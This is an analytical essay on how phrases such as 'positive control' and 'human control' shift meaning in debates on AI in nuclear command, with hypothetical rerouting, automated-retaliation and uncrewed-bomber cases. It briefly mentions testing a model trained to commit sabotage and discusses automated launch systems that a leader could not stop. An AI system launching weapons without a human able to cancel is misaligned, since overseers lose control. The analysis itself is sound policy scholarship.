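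Two hypothetical systems show the difference. In the first, a president decides to retaliate and presses a button, and software then picks the communication routes, unlocks the missiles and fires them. This satisfies the Biden–Xi formula because a human controlled the decision, but nobody took any positive action to carry it out. In the second, software decides to retaliate and sends the crews an order in the president's name, which they believe and obey. People act at every launch console, but the Biden–Xi formula is not satisfied because no human controlled the decision. Section 1638 covers the second system mainly through its wording on validating messages, because there was no presidential decision to execute.

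Shanahan restates the Biden–Xi position more broadly, as a consensus that AI must never supplant human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. That rule would exclude both invented systems. It may well be the better rule, but it adds a step that the leaders' statement, as Saalman describes it, does not mention. According to AI Frontiers, the two leaders agreed that AI should never have the authority to *initiate* a launch, which leaves open whether AI could carry one out after a person had initiated it.

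Earlier official wording went further than any of these. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan quotes a paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the United Nations the same year. It promises "human control and involvement" for actions critical to informing and executing such decisions, though it does not mention AI. The US State Department later put similar language in a draft of its declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

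The word "informing" extends the promise to the earlier step of warning of an attack. The best-known person at that step is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet watch officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the chance of a real attack at about even, had "a funny feeling" about the report, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He could not have ordered a launch, so a rule requiring human control of only the launch decision would not have required a person in his job.

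The promise about informing presumably means that a person must check a warning before leaders act on it. It can't mean that a person must handle every piece of data, because warning systems have depended on automation for decades. The sentence doesn't define "critical", so much depends on which actions officials consider critical.

The promise to keep a person in the loop also covers ending nuclear use so, oddly, a machine that detected a mistaken attack and called it off by itself would break it. The drafters more likely wanted to make sure leaders could stop a war once it had begun. But requiring a person to call off an attack could conflict with that aim when bombers are already on their way to a target.

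### Control, judgement and meaningful control

Saalman compares where China, India and the United States may apply "meaningful control", "human judgement" or "human control". The United States affirms human control over nuclear decisions, but asks for human judgement over the use of force with conventional weapons. Saalman points out that this difference could complicate rules for equipment that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, such as the Chinese CJ-10 cruise missile. If the United States had a similar missile, officials would be unsure which standard applied before anyone had chosen its warhead.

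Human judgement is also an imprecise standard. US policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Liang notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In its draft, the committee tries to make the phrase more specific by requiring, among other things, that operators can supervise a system, intervene and stop it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that contains the phrase.

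China's wording has moved back and forth. At the United Nations in 2021 it called for human control of "relevant weapon systems". In 2024 it joined the United States in naming nuclear weapons, and in a white paper of November 2025 it went back to "relevant weapon systems". The later wording could cover more weapons, but it doesn't explicitly include nuclear ones, and it drops the reference to a decision. Saalman adds that China's definition of human control remains unclear. These changes suggest that China has not committed itself to one wording. The white paper does not show that China has withdrawn its agreement with Biden, because a general paper on arms control need not repeat every earlier statement.

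India has said the least about nuclear weapons. At a UN forum on conventional weapons in 2025, it argued that human judgement and oversight are essential for autonomous weapons, but its officials have largely avoided commitments on AI in nuclear forces. So an Indian and an American speaker could both endorse "human judgement" without saying who may launch a nuclear missile.

| Wording | What a person must do | What machines may still do |
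|---|---|---|
| "Positive human control" (Horowitz and colleagues) | Act before the system can take the step in question | Everything before and after that step |
| "Positive human actions" (U.S. Congress) | Help to carry out the president's decision | Warn, advise and choose targets |
| Human control over the decision (Biden and Xi) | Decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Warn, advise and carry out the decision |
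| Human judgment in authorization or execution (Shanahan) | Think, and not merely act, when ordering or carrying out a launch | Warn and advise |
| Human in the loop for informing and executing (US review of 2022) | Take part in every critical action, from warning to termination | Whatever officials do not consider critical |
| "Meaningful human control" | Exercise real influence, to a degree that scholars dispute | Depends on the definition |

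The last column shows only what each phrase permits by itself. Other rules may forbid some of these uses, and most of these writers would not welcome all of them. Shanahan, for example, wants leaders to affirm human oversight in *all* aspects of deploying and using nuclear weapons, and he worries most about AI in intelligence and conventional systems that feed into nuclear decisions unnoticed.

The difference between "action" and "judgement" is clearest in a launch crew. An officer who turns a key when a light comes on has taken a positive human action but may not have judged anything. If "judgment in execution" means checking that the order is authentic, crews already exercise it. If it means asking whether the president is right to go to war, every crew would have a veto, and *a*, the probability of use given a valid order, would fall. Shanahan does not say which he means, though the narrower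 sense fits better with his description of US command as authority flowing down from the president.

General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, instead told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AI will stay "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", which Shanahan quotes with approval. Under this wording, humans are accountable for mistakes, but it doesn't specify any step at which a person must act. Cotton said in the same statement that his command would use AI to speed up decisions.

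### "Positive control" itself

The exact phrase "positive control" seems to be rare in recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons. It is not in section 1638, Liang's article or the body of Shanahan's, all of which concern how much people should control. The usual terms are "human control", "human judgement" and "in the loop". Hayes uses "positive control" in the assured-use meaning, but in an analysis that is not about AI.

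These few texts are too small a sample of the literature to show how common each meaning is. Lin's February 2025 search for works since 2022 that mentioned both AI and nuclear weapons found several hundred, and some of them may well use the phrase. But the idea of assured use is fairly common, even where writers don't call it "positive control." Horowitz and colleagues, for instance, suggest that uncrewed aircraft could relay messages if an enemy destroyed communication satellites, and that networks might learn to repair themselves under attack. Both proposals would raise *a*. A specialist might call that "more positive control" and see it as a reason to automate, whereas Horowitz and colleagues use "positive human control" to mean a restraint on automating.

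Two unrelated senses can add to the confusion. One comes from military airspace control, where controllers have positive control when they identify, track and direct aircraft electronically, mostly by radar and radio. The alternative is procedural control, in which pilots keep to agreed routes, heights and times. Being under positive control in this sense does not depend on whether an aircraft may attack. A bomber that a controller is guiding towards its target is under positive control the whole way. This sense matters for AI because someone who writes that a nuclear-armed drone must stay under positive control may mean only that its operators must not lose the radio link.

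In an experiment, a positive control is a case in which the effect is known to be present. If the test misses the effect there, a negative result elsewhere means little. AI evaluators also use the term this way. To check a test for hidden sabotage, they might first run it on a model they have trained to commit sabotage. Experimenters also use "negative controls", cases known to lack the effect, so a writer who uses both terms does not necessarily mean them in Steinbruner's sense.

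The experimental sense can also turn up in nuclear work. An engineer testing an AI early-warning system would want to feed it a realistic simulated attack to check that it raises the alarm, and would call that simulation a positive control. The training tape that caused the false alarm of November 1979 could have been used as a positive control if it had been kept out of the operational computer.

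## How a change of meaning spoils arguments about AI

An argument can fail because a term changes its meaning between one step and the next, a mistake that logicians call equivocation. Here is an invented argument about a new AI system for nuclear command:

1. Any AI in nuclear command must preserve positive control.
2. This system improves positive control.
3. Therefore, this system passes the test.

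If "positive control" means the same thing in both premises, the conclusion follows, because a system that improves something also preserves it. But suppose the first premise comes from a safety rule about preventing unauthorized acts, and the second from engineers who measured how often launch orders get through. The rule requires that *u*, the probability of use without a valid order, not rise. The engineers found that *a*, the probability of use given a valid order, has risen. Their finding is no evidence about *u*, so the system could still badly violate the rule.

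Anyone who wants to repair the argument has to choose one meaning. With the preventive meaning, the engineers need another study, because they counted genuine orders and not forged ones. With the assured-use meaning, their evidence fits, but the first premise is no longer a rule against unauthorized launches, so the conclusion shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about them.

The reverse error is to mistake a loss of assured use for a lapse in safety. Lin suggests that AI could help control access to nuclear weapons by recognizing authorized people from patterns in their behaviour, such as the way they walk. Suppose such a system locks out an officer whose sprained ankle has changed their walk, and the officer's crew therefore fails to carry out an order in an exercise. An analyst who uses the assured-use meaning could correctly report that AI had caused a loss of positive control. Readers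 who know the phrase from the surety rules might then think that an unauthorized person had gained access to a weapon. If officials responded by removing the system, they would make unauthorized access easier.

Lin's wording could also mislead a hasty reader. He writes that AI could "enhance human control over nuclear weapons", but his examples are about who gets near them. Besides recognizing people at the door, AI could search the large amount of information that the Pentagon gathers on people who work with nuclear weapons and flag worrying items for a person to review. Both uses would mainly lower *u* and would do little to help a president's order reach a submarine.

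### Rerouting launch messages

The basic fallacy is most tempting when a system delivers orders very well. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that AI could monitor a nuclear communications network continuously, find the best path for a message at any moment, and set up new paths when necessary. They thought this would probably make a crisis more stable. At the time, US and Russian doctrine both allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure, and a country whose network recovers quickly has less reason to escalate after such an attack.

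Most of the AI uses that Hruby and Miller discussed were hypothetical. Five years later, the Federation of American Scientists still describes rerouting as something AI *could* do, faster than human operators could. It finds that the United States has not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of its nuclear command system.

Lin offers criteria for judging how risky a use of AI would be, though he doesn't discuss rerouting. Rerouting looks less risky on some of them because engineers can check whether a message arrived, commercial networks face similar problems, and operators could go back to fixed routes if the software failed. It looks riskier on others because the stakes are enormous and nobody would have time to review each choice of route during an attack. Lin warns that the criteria don't add up to a single score. Taken together, they put rerouting somewhere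 between obviously sensible and obviously reckless.

Rerouting could raise *u* in several ways. Avin and Amadae (2019) explain in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* that engineers often protect a computer by limiting the points at which an attacker can interact with it, for example by disconnecting it from every network. Autonomous software usually needs many inputs, which give attackers more points to try. The software might also choose a path that bypasses key decision-makers and unintentionally gives some of their authority to others, which the Federation of American Scientists rates as a medium risk. If one of the people bypassed would have noticed a false order, *u* goes up.

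This need not happen if every crew authenticates orders with codes that the routing software never handles. Someone who takes over the software can then delay or lose an order but can't forge one, so the attack would lower *a* without changing *u*. How the crews check their orders may therefore matter more than whether AI chose the path.

Suppose, though, that rerouting raises *a* from 0.95 to 0.98 and doubles *u* from 1 to 2 in 10 million per year (invented figures). The software then strengthens positive control in the assured-use sense, because the share of valid orders that fail drops from 5% to 2%, but weakens it in the preventive sense, because use without a valid order becomes twice as likely.

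Under the bomber-procedure meaning, whether the software weakens positive control depends on where the extra risk comes from. The software doesn't change the rule that bombers turn back if they receive no order. But if the extra risk comes from forged go orders, bombers are more likely to attack without a valid order, which is a failure of the procedure. The procedure sets no standard for missiles.

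These verdicts don't settle whether a government should install the software. If the chance of a valid order in a given year is *p*, the software adds an average of 0.03 × *p* successful orders per year and one unordered use every 10 million years. The two increases are equal when *p* is about 1 in 300,000. An official who thinks a president is more likely than that to order a nuclear attack might conclude that the software is worth the added risk.

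That conclusion would be too quick, because it gives a successful order and an unordered use the same weight. The main benefit of a higher *a* is deterrence, and an adversary who would risk a 95% chance of retaliation would probably risk 98% too, but an unordered launch could start a war that nobody had chosen. In this example, though, "twice as likely" sounds worse than it is, since the chance of an unordered use over fifty years goes from about 5 to about 10 in a million. An official would need both pairs of figures to weigh these points, and the claim that AI "improves positive control" includes neither.

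### Automated retaliation

A system that launches by itself after an attack would automate much more than one that delivers a leader's order. Few scholars want to automate the use of nuclear weapons, but Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response based on AI. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the reasoning behind such proposals is that newer weapons leave less time to respond, so a first strike might cripple the command system before anyone could order retaliation.

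In the earlier example, retaliation was only 76% likely, mainly because an attack might leave nobody able to order it. If a machine that needs no surviving leader were 95% likely to retaliate after a real attack, that would be a large gain in assured use, in the wider sense Steinbruner had in mind.

Schwartz and Horowitz discuss another possible advantage of automation, that it might make a nuclear threat more believable. A leader who threatens a nuclear-armed country may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy both sides. A computer would follow its instructions whatever the consequences, unless its programmers had specified otherwise. Schwartz and Horowitz compare switching on such a system to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

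They tested the idea with three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, a Russian AI system will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system has been turned on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether Britain should defy it.

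The published article gives the main results of the first experiment. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, also reports the results of the other two.

| Participants | Expected chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
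| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, automating the threat made some participants more cautious, with 20% strongly opposed to defying it, compared with 10.9% for the other version. But more than 40% in each group still wanted Britain to defy Putin.

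The Members of Parliament are the most important sample, because they influence policy more than the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz also showed them a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, for which their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34.3%. Most of the increase in their estimates came from making the nuclear threat explicit, and automating it added almost nothing. Yet the politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

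These experiments are also only indirect evidence about automated *retaliation*. In the story, Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first, to keep territory it has invaded. And participants were told to assume that the system was on, whereas a real adversary might doubt it. The results show what people in Britain would believe about an automated threat, but they are not evidence that such a system would work, so they do not give a value for *a*.

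An automated system could still do very well on assured use. A leader who switches it on gives an order in advance that takes effect if an enemy attacks, even if the leader is dead by then. No crew member can refuse the order.

The same system is likely to fail under the preventive meaning, because it could launch when nobody had attacked. Hruby and Miller explain that AI can fail suddenly in situations that its training did not cover. There is little real data on failures of early-warning systems, so engineers would have to invent much of the training data. An outsider might also trigger a launch by sending the system false signals of an attack, without stealing a launch code. Because sensor data would then help authorize a launch, the military would have to guard it as closely as it guards the codes.

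In the first experiment, members of the public put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher when the system was automated. The Members of Parliament saw no significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%). Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith in the testing a country would do beforehand. Neither group had seen any test results, so their answers reflect their attitudes, not the actual size of *u*.

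A defender of automation could object that a launch on a false alarm would still be authorized. That depends on how the leader worded the advance order. Such a launch would fall outside an order to "launch if we are attacked" but within an order to "launch if the sensors report an attack". The second case resembles that of a president who orders retaliation on a false warning, which is not a loss of control under any of the three meanings. But this is a poor defence of the system, because the government could pass the test by rewording the order, without making a mistaken launch any less likely.

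Automation can also weaken assured use, which covers orders to hold fire as well as orders to attack. In the first experiment, participants read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. If that were true, Putin could change his mind and have no way to stop the launch.

An override would solve this problem, but it would also let the leader back down, and an enemy who knew that might find the threat less convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence about the final decision from their second experiment because a real system might well have an override. Automation still made the threat seem more credible, but it no longer had a significant effect on support for defying the threat. This fits the idea that an override weakens the threat, but the evidence is slight because chance could easily produce one weaker result.

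### A bomber with nobody aboard

A hypothetical uncrewed aircraft could take off on warning with a nuclear bomb, fly to a set point, and continue to its target only if it had received an authenticated go order. Otherwise it would fly home. Such a design has a clear appeal, since the Federation of American Scientists still counts the ability to be recalled as an advantage of bombers over missiles. The aircraft could follow the 1958 bomber procedure in every detail. Software could check the code, wait for a second message to confirm the first, and turn the aircraft around if either was missing.

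The uncrewed bomber would remove one of the procedure's weaknesses, its reliance on the crews' integrity, because there would be no officer aboard who could decide to start a war. But all the aircraft would probably run the same software, so their errors would no longer be independent.

Suppose that each false alarm brings a 1 in 10,000 chance of a software fault that sends all 100 aircraft on to attack. In the earlier example, where 100 crews made mistakes independently, the chance of any attack was about 1%. Here it is only 0.01%, but an attack would involve every bomber. The 1958 procedure does not help in choosing between these risks, because it forbids a bomber to attack without a go order, regardless of how many others attack.

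Jamming would also be a problem. Hruby and Miller noted in 2021 that autonomous systems had difficulty planning and controlling a route without satellite navigation. An aircraft that lost its satellite signal might fly past the set point without a go order. If a separate lock held, it would not drop its bomb, but it could still look like an attacker on the other side's radar.

Whether this bomber is under human control depends on which human act someone considers essential. A person must decide to use nuclear weapons, so the bomber satisfies the statement by Biden and Xi. It may also satisfy section 1638, because officers could help carry out the decision by transmitting the go order. But if human control requires a person who can refuse at the moment of release, the bomber is not under human control, because nobody is there to do so.

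Hruby and Miller favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until engineers understand the technology better, but this would not settle the matter either. A supporter of the bomber could say that it is not *fully* autonomous, because it needs the president's order to attack. An opponent could answer that nobody checks the target, the route or the state of the weapon after that order.

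The president's act could also involve little independent judgment. Lin describes an automated chain that starts with sensor data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader, who is in the loop but has no other information on which to base a decision. If such a chain led to a go order for uncrewed bombers, the president might be the only person able to question the attack, and would have only the machine's advice to go on. An official could then truthfully say that the aircraft "follow positive control procedures" while revealing very little about human control.

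### Whether context removes the ambiguity

The obvious objection is that people read phrases in context. In its discussion of AI and the coded locks on weapons, the Federation of American Scientists suggests that better verification might strengthen positive control, which it explains in brackets as "ensuring authorized use". It adds that the same tools might strengthen negative control, and explains that term too. Nobody who reads the whole sentence could confuse the two. Specialists can often manage without such explanations, because they know that a rule about couriers' receipts is about custody.

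This is a good answer for a single document by a careful writer, but it is less convincing for policy arguments, which often take a rule from one document and a finding from another. An official could combine the Department of Defense's rule about maintaining positive control in war, which is mainly about custody, with the first half of the Federation's sentence and conclude that AI would help units to comply. Both quotations would be accurate, and each is clear enough in its original document, but the official would have lost that context by joining them.

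The conclusion in this invented example might be true, since the Federation thinks AI could also help prevent unauthorized use. But the support for it is in the half of the sentence that the official left out. The Federation also warns that AI might shorten the time people have to decide, and notes that designers made these locks partly to slow things down.

Actual examples of the mistake are harder to find. Hruby and Miller judge rerouting by its effect on stability and do not rest their case on "positive control". Schwartz and Horowitz treat the credibility of a threat and the risk of an accident separately. The Federation comes a little closer to the mistake, because it defines positive control as assured use and, on the next page, quotes the words "positive human actions" from section 1638, where "positive" marks a restraint on machines. But it draws no inference from one meaning to the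 other. Encode's summary of section 1638 refers to authorizing a decision where the section refers to executing it, but this is a loose paraphrase, not an argument that depends on two meanings.

Nobody quoted so far has reached a conclusion about AI by moving from one meaning of "positive control" to another, so the three cases show the harm only in principle. A published example may well exist among the hundreds of works on AI and nuclear weapons that Lin's search found. Specialists may also avoid the mistake because context usually makes the meaning clear, which would support the objection. The lack of examples could also be because few writers on AI use the exact phrase.

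### The same claims without the phrase

Writers can avoid the problem by stating the two demands separately, so that readers can see which one a new system would help and which it might harm. Avin and Amadae do this in terms borrowed from computer security. They write that nuclear deterrence presumably requires a policy that always allows authorized personnel to detect threats that call for a nuclear response, and to launch that response. The policy must also never allow unauthorized personnel to launch nuclear weapons.

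Their wording needs one change before it fits automated systems. A machine that launches on a false alarm is not "unauthorized personnel", so a literal reader could conclude that it meets the second demand. It is safer to ask what happens when there is no valid order, whoever or whatever causes the launch. For automated retaliation, the advance order should count as valid only after a real attack. Otherwise, a launch on a false alarm could be described as following a valid order.

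| Claim with "positive control" | With a valid order | Without a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| "Rerouting improves positive control." | Crews carry out 98% of orders instead of 95%. | The yearly chance of use rises from 1 to 2 in 10 million. |
| "Automated retaliation guarantees positive control." | After a real attack, the system can launch even if the leadership is dead. | False or forged sensor data could cause a launch. |
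| "The uncrewed bomber stays under positive control." | Aircraft that receive the go order attack, and the others turn back. | All the aircraft turn back, unless a fault or a forged order sends them on. |

The first row uses the invented figures. A government would need its own estimates of *a* and *u* for the other two systems, and *u* would probably be much harder to estimate.

Two of the rewritten claims also need an extra sentence, because the two demands do not cover everything that people want from human control. For automated retaliation, the extra sentence could be "Once the system is on, the leader can still cancel the launch", if that is true. For the bomber, it could be "After the go order, no person has to act before the bomb is released".
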